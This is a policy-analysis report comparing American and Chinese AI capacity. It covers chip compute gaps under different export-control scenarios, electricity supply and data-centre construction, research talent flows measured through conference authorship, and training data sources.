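In the first scenario, Trump strikes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, his administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for the H200. Rhodium runs each scenario with a weak and a successful expansion of Chinese chip production. The last column below restates the 2030 gap as a percentage.

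| Policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Chinese compute in 2030, as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 times | 5 times | 20% |
| Transactional | Successful | 7 times | 3 times | 33% |
| Strict | Weak | 12 times | 17 times | 6% |
| Strict | Successful | 12 times | 5 times | 20% |

Under the transactional policy, the gap falls from its 2027 peak even if Chinese factories make fewer chips than expected, because Chinese companies can rent chips from the cloud providers that are expanding quickly in the United States.

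Under strict enforcement, the gap doubles in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. The gap would double even if China lost no chips, provided American compute grew 2.5-fold in a year and Chinese companies could add to their 5.3 million H100e only what their own factories made in 2026, about 1.1 million.

Under strict enforcement, the gap after 2027 depends almost entirely on Chinese chip production, so the two results for 2030 are far apart. But the ratios exaggerate this difference, and Chinese production and American policy matter about equally by 2030. If the American total is the same in every case, successful production adds 13 or 14 percentage points to China's relative compute under either policy, and access to American chips adds about as much.

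Rhodium's successful case looks very optimistic next to Epoch AI's forecasts, which imply that Nvidia will make about 100 million H100e in 2028. Even if Nvidia's output then stopped growing, and 70% of it went to the United States, American data centres would hold about 250 million H100e by the end of 2030, counting the roughly 36 million there at the end of 2026 and nothing for 2027. Chinese companies would need 50 million to narrow the gap to 5 times. In Epoch AI's hopeful scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030, after much smaller amounts in earlier years.

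China's official plans are less ambitious too. Hart reports a government target of 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030, which would be about six times the official total for the end of 2025 if both figures use the same number format. The world's compute has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year. A fivefold gap under strict enforcement therefore seems unlikely by 2030, unless the American build-out slows sharply or Chinese chipmakers do much better than Epoch AI expects.

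Rhodium thinks neither policy will be carried out in full. Fear of Chinese retaliation, for example through China's hold on critical raw materials, discourages strict enforcement, and technology executives' influence on the White House rises and falls. A muddled policy in between also has drawbacks, since Beijing would keep working towards self-reliance anyway. Rhodium also argues that either policy requires the United States to first stop Chinese companies from getting American chips through smuggling and unregulated rentals, because Washington can't use access to the chips as leverage while Chinese companies already have it.

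Which year's compute gap matters most depends on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that can build their successors without human help. If it arrives by 2028 and gives the leader a decisive advantage, whether the gap is 7 or 12 times in 2027 could settle the contest before new Chinese factories matter much. If its effects are gradual, Chinese production around 2030 matters much more, and so does Huang's warning about self-reliance.

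## Electricity and data centre construction

China has plenty of electricity for the chips its factories will add. It used 10,400 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to National Energy Administration data in Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). The United States used 4,195 TWh, according to US Energy Information Administration data in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. But it is hard to tell from a national total whether a particular data centre can get a grid connection, and American developers have trouble getting them.

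### How much power each country has

China's lead over the United States is larger in electricity demand growth than in total use. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects Chinese demand to rise by about 520 TWh a year until 2030. It expects American demand to rise by about 84 TWh a year, or a little over 420 TWh in five years, an amount China would add in about ten months.

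China had 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, 16.1% more than a year earlier (Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026)). It added about 540 gigawatts that year, while the United States adds tens of gigawatts a year. About 80% of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which generate far less electricity over a year than they would at full capacity, so growth in annual generation, measured in TWh, is the fairer comparison.

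China's spare power varies by the hour. Average use in 2025 was about 1,190 gigawatts, and China had about 2,050 gigawatts of plants other than wind and solar, so it usually has a lot in reserve. It has much less on hot evenings, when air conditioners are on and the sun is down. The China Electricity Council, an industry association, expects supply to match demand overall in 2026 but to be tight in some regions in summer (Zhitong Finance's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*). American reserves are shrinking as demand grows again after a long stagnation. There is no sign of a national shortage yet, since average wholesale prices in the second quarter of 2026 were about the same as a year earlier (IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*).

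In 2025, energy-intensive industries paid at least a third more for electricity in China than in the United States. This follows from IEA figures in Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026), which show that such industries in the European Union paid more than twice the American price and nearly 50% more than the Chinese price. Some Chinese data centres may pay less, particularly those near large wind and solar farms.

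American data centres use more electricity than Chinese ones, though nobody knows exactly how much more. *Energy demand from AI* gives the IEA's figures for 2024, except the one for China, which is from Yuan (2025), *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* gives a different estimate by the International Data Center Authority, a think tank.

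| Estimate | Year | United States (TWh) | China (TWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2024 | about 185 | about 100 | 1.8 |
| ARI | 2024 | 184 to 231 | 140 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| International Data Center Authority | 2025 | 256 | 74 | 3.4 |

According to Dialogue Earth, a Chinese newspaper put computing at 1.6% of China's electricity use in 2025, or about 165 TWh, which is higher than any of the figures above for China. All these totals include ordinary servers.

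### From application to operation in the United States

An American developer first needs a site and permits, and governments have tried to make this step easier. At least 37 states offered data centres tax breaks in late 2025. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells agencies to speed up environmental reviews and open federal land to data centres, as ARI notes.

The developer also has to apply for a grid connection. Engineers study whether the local lines and power stations can carry the load and what the grid operator would have to upgrade. In Texas, applications from large users grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, far above the state's record demand of 85 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of these projects, but engineers still have to study them. In many parts of the world, getting a connection now takes five to ten years.

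Builders can finish the data centre itself in one or two years, but the electrical equipment often takes longer. The average wait is two to three years for a transformer and about five years for a large gas turbine.

To avoid the wait for a grid connection, some developers plan to generate their own power. One large site in Tennessee started with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines and used fewer of them once it had a grid connection of 150 megawatts. Turbines break down and need maintenance, so a data centre that relies on them has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in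 the United States.

On-site power is expensive, but the extra cost is small compared with the cost of an AI data centre. With less reliable turbines, on-site power can reach about $200 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $60 from the grid in the cheapest states. That adds roughly $1,200 a year for each kilowatt. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build, so its owner loses far more by leaving the chips idle than by paying extra for electricity. However, developers willing to pay more still have to wait for turbines.

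Local opposition can stop a project at any of these stages. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion. Residents worry about their electricity bills and the local environment. Regulators or utilities in 24 states have proposed or adopted terms that make data centres bear more of the cost and risk of new power lines.

### What American builders buy from China

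China processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, according to ARI. These metals go into wind turbines, electric motors and the magnets in data-centre cooling systems. China also refines 99% of the world's gallium, which some of the newest power electronics need, and has about 99% of the factory capacity for the most common type of grid battery.

Batteries are becoming more important because thousands of AI chips start and stop working at the same time. The IEA reports that an AI data centre's power use can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. A gas turbine can't follow such a swing without batteries or similar equipment.

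If China cut off these supplies, new American sites would probably cost more and take longer to build, and those with their own power plants would be affected most. Construction would not stop altogether. The leading makers of large gas turbines are American, German and Japanese, though they may need Chinese materials, and many data centres still use older electrical designs that don't depend on gallium. Existing data centres would mostly keep running.

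China's hold on these materials may matter more as a threat than as an actual cutoff. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that this hold has made Washington reluctant to retaliate against Beijing. If that reluctance extends to enforcing the chip controls, as Rhodium Group expects, China could use its minerals to get more chips without stopping any American data centre.

### Building in China, and the move west

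Chinese data centres mostly take their power from the grid, which has enough coal plants to supply them reliably, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. Their developers face stricter efficiency rules. A new large data centre may use at most 1.25 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers, and the limit is 1.2 in the eight national computing hubs. New projects in the hubs must also get at least 80% of their power from renewables.

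Figures on how long Chinese projects wait for a grid connection are scarce. Central planning probably helps, and in June 2026 the government included computing power in a national energy plan for the first time. But problems remain. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that a deputy at the annual session of China's legislature in March called for national coordination of power and computing so that the grid could keep up.

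China's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme, which began in 2022, encourages developers to build data centres near the big solar and wind farms in the west, but most users live in the east. Distance adds delay, so the programme sends work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis, to the west. The delay matters little for AI. A signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back through optical fibre, and a chatbot takes much longer to write an answer.

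Idle capacity has been a bigger cost. Senior officials, including President Xi Jinping, have warned against building too many data centres, developers have cancelled many projects, and the government has planned a network to resell unused capacity. Empty racks are common even around Horinger. They waste money, but they mean some space and power would be ready if China suddenly got more chips.

The programme was also meant to use western renewable power. When wind and solar farms there produce more than the lines can carry or nearby customers need, grid operators switch some of them off, a practice called curtailment. A data centre next door can use part of that power, but it also runs at night and in still weather, so it needs storage or a grid connection. The power could instead go east, but Yuan notes that long-distance transmission is expensive and that trading renewable power between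 provinces remains difficult. Cooling data centres also takes a lot of water, which is scarce in much of the west. Most Chinese data centres are still in the east, where coal provides about 70% of the electricity.

### The power needed for one million H100e

Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. The comparison below uses the 910C, because Huawei was not due to deliver its newer 950DT systems in large numbers before the end of 2026.

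Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger implies that Huawei hardware uses about 2 kilowatts per H100e. This assumes that the three buildings in operation have three-quarters of the site's 286 megawatts and that 76% of their racks are full, so that about 163 megawatts powers 81,000 H100e.

A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, rated at about 292 H100e, has 1.8 times the rack's computing power, so the rack provides about 160 H100e, at 0.8 kilowatts each. Both sites are assumed to run at full power all year and to need another 20% for cooling and other equipment, which is the legal limit in China's hubs.

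| For one million H100e | Nvidia Blackwell in the United States | Huawei 910C in China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 0.8 gigawatts | 2.0 gigawatts |
| Whole data centre | about 1.0 gigawatt | 2.4 gigawatts |
| Electricity in a year | 8.4 TWh | 21 TWh |
| Expected national growth in a year | 84 TWh | 520 TWh |
| Share of that growth | 10% | 4% |

Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's, but China's electricity demand is growing six times as fast as that of the United States, so China can absorb the load more easily. The Nvidia figure is close to the 1.1 kilowatts per H100e in OpenAI's data centres, which also contain older chips. The Huawei figure is less certain, and may be too low if Huawei's chips fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do. If they did only half as much useful work as the comparison assumes, the load would equal 8% of a year's growth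 in China's electricity demand, still a smaller share than in the United States.

Even free electricity would not offset the higher price of Huawei's chips. European industry pays about $150 per megawatt-hour, which suggests a price of around $100 in China. At that price, the electricity for one million H100e of Huawei chips would cost $2.1 billion a year. On Epoch AI's price guesses, the chips would cost about $40 billion, compared with $12 billion for the same rated computing power from Nvidia. If the Chinese government gave the electricity away for five years, the saving would cover little more than a third of the difference.

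### When power would become the limit

The United States is already close to this point. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026. If 70% go to American data centres and each needs as much power as a Blackwell, they will use 78 TWh a year at full power, or just under 60 TWh at the 75% of capacity that large American data centres typically use. Google's chips will add to that demand. The IEA expects all American data centres to add only about 42 TWh a year.

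Retiring old chips will free some electricity, and the IEA's forecast may be too low. The Energy Information Administration expects total American demand to grow by 131 TWh in 2027, well above the IEA's average. Still, unless developers find power faster than the IEA expects, many new chips will have to wait for it. Chips are also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Shortages of power and chips are both limiting American companies, and power could become the tighter limit in 2027.

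In China, the supply of chips limits AI computing power far more than electricity does. The roughly 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies will make in 2026 would need about 23 TWh a year, less than 5% of the country's expected growth in electricity demand. The IEA projected in 2025 that Chinese data centres' electricity use would grow by about 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030, or 29 TWh a year, while the newspaper cited by Dialogue Earth forecasts growth of more than 100 TWh a year, over three times as much. To use that much on AI, China would have to install almost 5 million H100e of Huawei chips every year. The IEA's figure fits the likely supply of chips much better.

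Power could start to limit China around 2030 if Epoch AI's optimistic scenario comes true and Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s that year. At the efficiency of Huawei's 910C, those chips would take half to three-quarters of a year's growth in Chinese electricity. If Huawei doubled its chips' efficiency by then, they would take a quarter to a third, which the country could probably manage, though some regions might struggle.

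### Could energy overturn the American lead?

Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told Ostrovsky that of the main inputs to AI, energy "is the one where the U.S. is least competitive". ARI thinks China may be better placed to expand its computing infrastructure in the long term, and JPMorganChase sees a widening energy gap as a constraint on the American lead in hardware. Energy does favour China, but the American lead in chips is so large that China's energy advantage would take years to overcome it.

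If American data centres gain only the 42 TWh a year that the IEA expects and use all of it for AI, they would be able to power another 5 million H100e of Blackwell chips each year, more than four times what Chinese companies will make in 2026. If chip efficiency keeps improving as fast as it did between Nvidia's A100 and B200, 42 TWh would power about 15 million new H100e in 2030.

That is about as many as Huawei would make in 2030 in Epoch AI's hopeful scenario. The United States would have about 78 million H100e by the end of 2030, assuming it starts with 36 million at the end of 2026 and all of those have power. Chinese companies, starting from 5.3 million, might have around 30 million. So if American power grew slowly and Chinese chipmaking went very well, the ratio of compute in the United States to compute Chinese companies can use would fall from about 7:1 to between 2:1 and 3:1.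 China could then overtake the United States during the 2030s if American data centres still couldn't get more power.

China could benefit from its electricity supply much sooner if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Blackwell chips equivalent to ten million H100s would need about 84 TWh a year, which is as much as the expected yearly growth in American electricity demand but only 16% of the expected growth in China's. Export controls therefore matter more as American power gets scarcer, because chips that had to wait for a power connection in the United States might get one quickly in China.

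## Researchers and engineers

Whether China leads the United States in skilled people depends on which people one counts. China trains many more science and engineering graduates and has more working engineers. A much smaller group leads the research behind frontier models, and it is less clear which country has more of those people.

Few people appear to lead frontier AI research, judging by the teams behind individual models. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) counts about 150 research and engineering staff credited on DeepSeek's V3 paper, and only 18 core contributors to R1. The Economist found 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff. Perhaps a dozen companies in the two countries build models at or near the frontier, so at most a few thousand people lead this research, and possibly only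 a few hundred.

### Graduates and working engineers

The table compares the larger groups. The figures for doctorates and software engineers come from ARI, and those in the other two rows come from Phoenix's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

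| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM bachelor's degrees, 2020 | 1.7 million | 0.5 million | 3.4 |
| STEM doctorates, 2025 (projected) | 77,000 | 40,000 | 1.9 |
| Software engineers, 2023 | 7 million | 4 million | 1.8 |
| Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |

China produces more STEM graduates than the United States because it has more people and because about two-fifths of its university students study STEM, roughly double the American share. But the United States awards about twice as many STEM doctorates per person, many of them to foreign students. Temporary visa holders earned 59% of American doctorates in computer science, according to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking*. Degree counts don't show how good the graduates are or how many of them go into AI. Brookings argues that average quality matters less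 than whether China produces enough top graduates, and that it increasingly does.

The count of software engineers is also a loose measure, since most of them don't help build AI models. ARI could not find good data on the engineers who run large clusters of chips or turn models into products, though both jobs affect how much a country gets out of its research.

The number of active AI researchers looks more relevant, but two respected sources disagree on it. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States. Students make up 47% of the Chinese group and about 30% in Western countries, so without students the figures would be about 27,000 and 10,000. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, concludes that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far" (Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly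 erased’ America’s lead in AI*). The most likely explanation is that the Index includes developers, many of whom build AI products without publishing papers.

### What conference papers show

Most studies of top researchers count the authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. The think tank MacroPolo, which has since closed, began this work with the 2019 conference and repeated it in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). It treated a researcher's first degree as a rough sign of origin. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025. Ma and Binyi Yang published a larger study in September 2026, Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

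| Study | Conference | Authors in sample | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 2019 | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| MacroPolo | 2022 | 867 | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| The Economist | 2025 | almost 4,000 | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| Carnegie China | 2025 | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

The workplace figures for 2019 and 2022 come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The Carnegie China study uses its own baseline for 2022, with 46% working in the United States and 27% in China, so its two years are best compared with each other.

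The Economist's five-point Chinese lead would be weak evidence alone, because a random sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about four points on each share. Carnegie China's sample is much larger but not random. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the study covers the roughly 40% of 25,677 authors who had entered a full career history on the submissions website. Chinese and American researchers may not be equally likely to do so. Still, both studies put China ahead by similar amounts, and the change since 2019 is far too large to be a sampling error.

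The number of conference authors working in the United States rose at least 2.7-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their share fell because the number in China grew much faster. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. MacroPolo's sample implies that at most about 3,200 authors worked in the United States in 2019, and Carnegie China's shares imply about 8,800 in 2025.

That growth also makes "top researchers" a less accurate label, since the group now has more than 25,000 people, several times the number who lead frontier research. MacroPolo tried to isolate a smaller elite by looking at everyone whose paper earned an oral presentation, about the top 2%. In 2022 that was 955 people, and far more of them still worked in the United States than in any other country. The American lead in this group has probably narrowed since, given how much China's share of the broader group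 has risen.

Publishing habits bias these counts in China's favour. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need top conference papers for promotion, and that Chinese companies tend to publish their methods while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. A researcher who leaves an American university for OpenAI and stops publishing is no longer counted, despite still working in the United States. For the same reason, The Economist's projection that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 is a better forecast of conference papers than of research ability.

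Rankings of institutions depend heavily on the counting method. Carnegie China puts Peking University and Tsinghua University first and second for 2025, with KAIST of South Korea third. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites another ranking based on the same conference, with Tsinghua first and Google second. MacroPolo divides the credit for each paper among its authors. According to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), a chart that spread online that year instead gave every institution on a paper full credit, which favours institutions that collaborate a lot.

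Citations have similar problems. According to the AI Index, Chinese publications received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024 and American ones 12.6%. The think tank MacroPolo warns in its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* that citation counts favor survey papers and groups of researchers who agree to cite each other, and that they usually give China a larger share than conference papers do. The Chinese commentator 席 (2026) argues in *全球AI人才数据图引发热议* that charts of this kind show real progress in Chinese research but do not show that China has overtaken the United States in AI as a whole.

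### Who built DeepSeek's models

Studying researchers at one successful company avoids part of this problem, because they have already built a strong model. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and found career records for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, most for just one year.

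An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) adds the papers for DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models, bringing the pool to 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers are known, 145 (53.5%) had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China.

The studies support the view that China can train frontier researchers at home, but the career records contain likely errors. The records link DeepSeek's authors to Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell company and a Florida health insurer. They also show a Wenfeng Liang, which is the name of DeepSeek's chief executive, moving repeatedly between China and the United States. Many Chinese researchers share names, so the catalogue has probably merged some researchers with namesakes. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China.

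If the catalogue wrongly lists American careers for some of DeepSeek's authors, the share who never left China is even higher than the studies report. Such errors would also weaken the studies' other main conclusion, that American universities train people who take their skills back to China, and may inflate the citation counts of authors with American experience. Another weakness is that the author lists include people who labelled data or worked on legal compliance, who made up almost a quarter of the names on the V3 paper.

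### Where Chinese-born researchers go

In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked in the United States. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This sample is a better guide than the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers to whether Chinese researchers in the United States go home, because anyone who joined a Chinese company is likely to be in China.

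But even a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Five others became professors at leading Chinese universities, where they can train many more researchers.

The larger change has been among people who never leave China. About a third of the 2019 NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China. That share rose to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025, according to The Economist, and Carnegie China's figures are almost the same. The share of Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad who had gone back also rose, from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. That is compatible with the 87% who stayed, since Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already settled in America, while The Economist's figures include recent graduates and people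 who studied in other countries.

The United States still depends on its Chinese researchers. In The Economist's sample, about 35% of the 2025 authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from America. Those with Chinese degrees made up about 11% of all authors in the sample. If they had all been working in China instead, China's share of authors would have been 48% and America's 21%.

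The sources disagree on whether this dependence is growing. KrASIA reports that MacroPolo's figure for 2022 was 38%, which would imply a small fall by 2025. Carnegie China finds a rise of four percentage points over the same period. Either way, Chinese researchers remain a large part of American AI, while a growing majority of their classmates stay in China.

### Visas, security checks and recruitment

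The AI Index reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and Rogelberg reports an 80% drop in the past year. Together, these figures mean that the inflow a year earlier was still a little over half its 2017 level. More scholars still enter the country than leave it, so their total number there is growing slowly.

Such a sudden fall fits the American policies of 2025 better than a gradual improvement in Chinese universities. The Trump administration cut research funding and introduced a $100,000 charge for new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. In 2026 it proposed a $103,265 fee. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked about its researchers' ties to China. But nobody has separated the effects of these measures, and the decline began long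 before them.

Suspicion of Chinese researchers has also built up over years. American prosecutors indicted several in well-publicised cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Some researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had searched their electronic devices or those of friends. Getting home is also harder, because there were fewer than 30% as many daily flights between the two countries in late 2025 as before the pandemic.

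A $100,000 visa charge can prevent a university or small start-up from hiring a foreign researcher, but it hardly matters to a company recruiting a top one, since American companies have reportedly offered bonuses of up to $100 million. Security checks and travel scrutiny have a similarly uneven effect. An analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," he said, meaning the know-how that people pick up by working together and seldom write down. Losing this exchange would hurt China if American laboratories know more about training frontier models than they publish. American laboratories would also lose contact with Chinese work on efficiency.

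China recruits researchers more directly. Its Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, and ARI reports signing bonuses above $400,000 for the most sought-after people. Some Chinese AI and chip firms now also give engineers shares to keep them. Government money alone cannot match the best American offers. Recent returnees told The Economist that they went back for a strong job market, interesting work and family, though some still thought America had the better research environment.

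These programmes work much better on Chinese researchers abroad than on foreigners. China has introduced a visa for scientists and generous grants, but for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved in the opposite direction (The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026)). The United States can still recruit from the whole world, while China relies almost entirely on its own population. That population is so large that relying on it has not held China back much so far.

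### What researchers can do with fewer chips

Researchers looking for better algorithms usually start by training a small model with and without a proposed change and comparing the results. Promising changes then need larger tests, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Suppose a laboratory has 50,000 H100e, uses half of them for research, and needs 1,000 for a week to run one serious test. It can run 25 tests at a time, or 1,300 a year. A laboratory with a seventh as many chips, matching the gap in compute between the two countries, can run about 190. Hiring twice as many researchers would not let the smaller laboratory run more of these tests. The extra researchers might help it choose better tests, but at some point its researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

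The shortage also changes what people work on. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Chinese laboratories put much more of their effort into efficiency, largely out of necessity. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek designed a sparse attention method that skips most of them, and Zhipu adopted it. Moonshot built a different shortcut for texts of up to a million tokens. Chinese developers have also worked hard to store model weights as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but can make a model worse if they compress it too far.

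These efficiency gains don't remove the disadvantage, because American companies can read the published methods and apply them to many more chips. Access to advanced computing also affects recruitment. ARI lists it among the main reasons researchers choose the United States, so the export controls may help American companies keep their staff. American academics benefit less, since universities have far fewer chips than the big companies.

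### If AI does more of the research

China's large workforce would be worth less if AI agents could do most of an engineer's job. Some companies already say they need fewer people for the same programming work. ARI says demand for junior engineers could fall while rare talent becomes more valuable, or junior engineers could move to other useful work, in which case the country with more of them would produce more.

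America's lead in chips could soon offset China's larger number of software engineers. China has 7 million and the United States 4 million. Suppose AI agents are equally good in both countries, and each country uses the same share of its chips to run them. With a 7 to 1 lead in chips, the United States would get 7 times as much work from its agents. When China's agents do the work of 500,000 engineers, America's would do the work of 3.5 million, and both countries would have the equivalent of 7.5 million engineers. Any further growth in agents would put the United States ahead.

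The case for a large workforce is that agents can't yet do all the work. If AI writes code almost for free, progress depends more on the remaining tasks, such as repairing a data centre or fitting a model into a factory's machinery. China's government cares a great deal about the second kind of task, and Chan describes its main aim as using AI throughout the economy rather than reaching human-level AI first. Daniel Hook, the head of Digital Science, expects China's pool of young, AI-literate workers to produce many new companies. The next generation of research leaders will also come from today's junior engineers, unless AI takes over research leadership too.

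The argument that automation favours the country with more chips over the one with more people looks stronger for frontier research, which needs few people and a lot of compute. China's engineers should stay valuable for longer in spreading AI through the economy. AI agents also compete with experiments for chips, so a Chinese laboratory that is short of compute can't hand its research to agents without giving up some experiments. That gives it more reason than an American laboratory to keep its human researchers.

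## Training data

China's population is also a source of data. ARI counts more than 700 million surveillance cameras and over a billion internet users in China, compared with 316 million internet users in the United States. Having more of this data helps with some kinds of AI, such as facial recognition. But it is a poor guide to who can build a frontier model, because developers train those models mainly on text that both countries can download and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

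### What each stage of training uses

Pretraining begins with a crawl, a copy of a huge number of web pages that a program has collected by following links. Developers remove duplicates and spam, then train the model to predict each next token in the remaining text. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes its crawls for free, and companies including Google and Meta have made filtered training sets from them.

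A company doesn't need a large store of user data to build a leading model, since Anthropic and DeepSeek both do so without owning a social network or a search engine. If a billion people each typed 100 words a day, they would write nearly 50 trillion tokens a year, more than the roughly 35 trillion that Meituan used to pretrain LongCat-2.0. But most of that text would be short, repetitive messages that teach a model little about chemistry or programming, and it would be on the servers of a few large companies that don't share it.

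For fine-tuning, people write good answers or correct a model's bad ones. A large workforce helps, particularly if wages are low. Baidu has set up centres where thousands of people label data. But as models improve, ordinary workers find fewer mistakes to correct, and developers need doctors, lawyers and engineers instead. China has plenty of those too, so its population is more useful for fine-tuning than for other stages of training.

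Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be checked, such as faulty programs with tests that a repaired version must pass. A small team can write thousands of these, and having more internet users would not make the work much easier. Street footage does not help either, because it contains almost no text and no problems for the model to solve.

### Chinese and English text online

English is the language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Voronoi's *Visualizing the Most Used Languages on the Internet* puts Chinese at 1.4% of the top 10 million sites, although 14.3% of the world's people speak it. That makes about 35 English sites for every Chinese one. The ratio is rough, because the Chinese figure may be older and both figures count sites regardless of how much text each contains.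 People in China also do much of their writing inside apps that crawlers can't enter, so the 1.4% figure greatly understates the amount of Chinese text, but much of that text is hard to collect.

This shortage hampers Chinese developers less than one might expect, because they can also train on English text, and a model can use much of what it learns in one language when answering in another. ARI even sees a Chinese advantage in web access. Many Chinese sites block foreign visitors or require a phone number linked to a government ID, while American sites that block scraping tend to block it from everywhere. This imbalance mostly deprives American developers of material in Chinese, which would help them serve Chinese users more than it would help their models write code or do science.

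Public text may no longer give either country much of an advantage. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the risks of economic ties with China, concludes that frontier developers have largely used up the open web. The data that remains scarce is held inside companies and machines.

Censorship further limits China's supply of training data. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) describes official Chinese standards from August 2025 that list a "correct" viewpoint as a mark of a high-quality dataset and bar anything that violates "socialist core values". Filtering costs money and weakens models on politics and modern history. It probably does little harm in other subjects, because censors have no reason to remove mathematics or working code.

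American companies collect data from much more of the world than Chinese companies do. Google, YouTube, X and Facebook have users in nearly every country, and ARI notes that American firms can move data under well-established agreements with the European Union and Britain. ARI thinks this gives them better access to private code, financial records and company correspondence, which are useful for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But storing a customer's files doesn't give a company the right to train on them, and many business customers refuse to allow it.

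Paying customers are also valuable because they bring hard tasks and complain when a model fails. OpenAI and Anthropic have much larger AI revenue than Chinese companies, so they probably see many more of these failures. Chinese developers also lose some of this information when they release their weights, because other companies can then serve the models. When other companies took over most of the OpenRouter traffic for Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash, Zhipu could no longer learn from those requests.

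### Copyright and personal data

Around mid-2025, ARI counted at least 47 American copyright suits over AI training data and around five Chinese ones. It argued that Chinese companies face less legal uncertainty, partly because the Communist Party could end the suits if it chose to. The number of suits is a weak measure of that uncertainty, because the law can be unsettled even where there are few suits.

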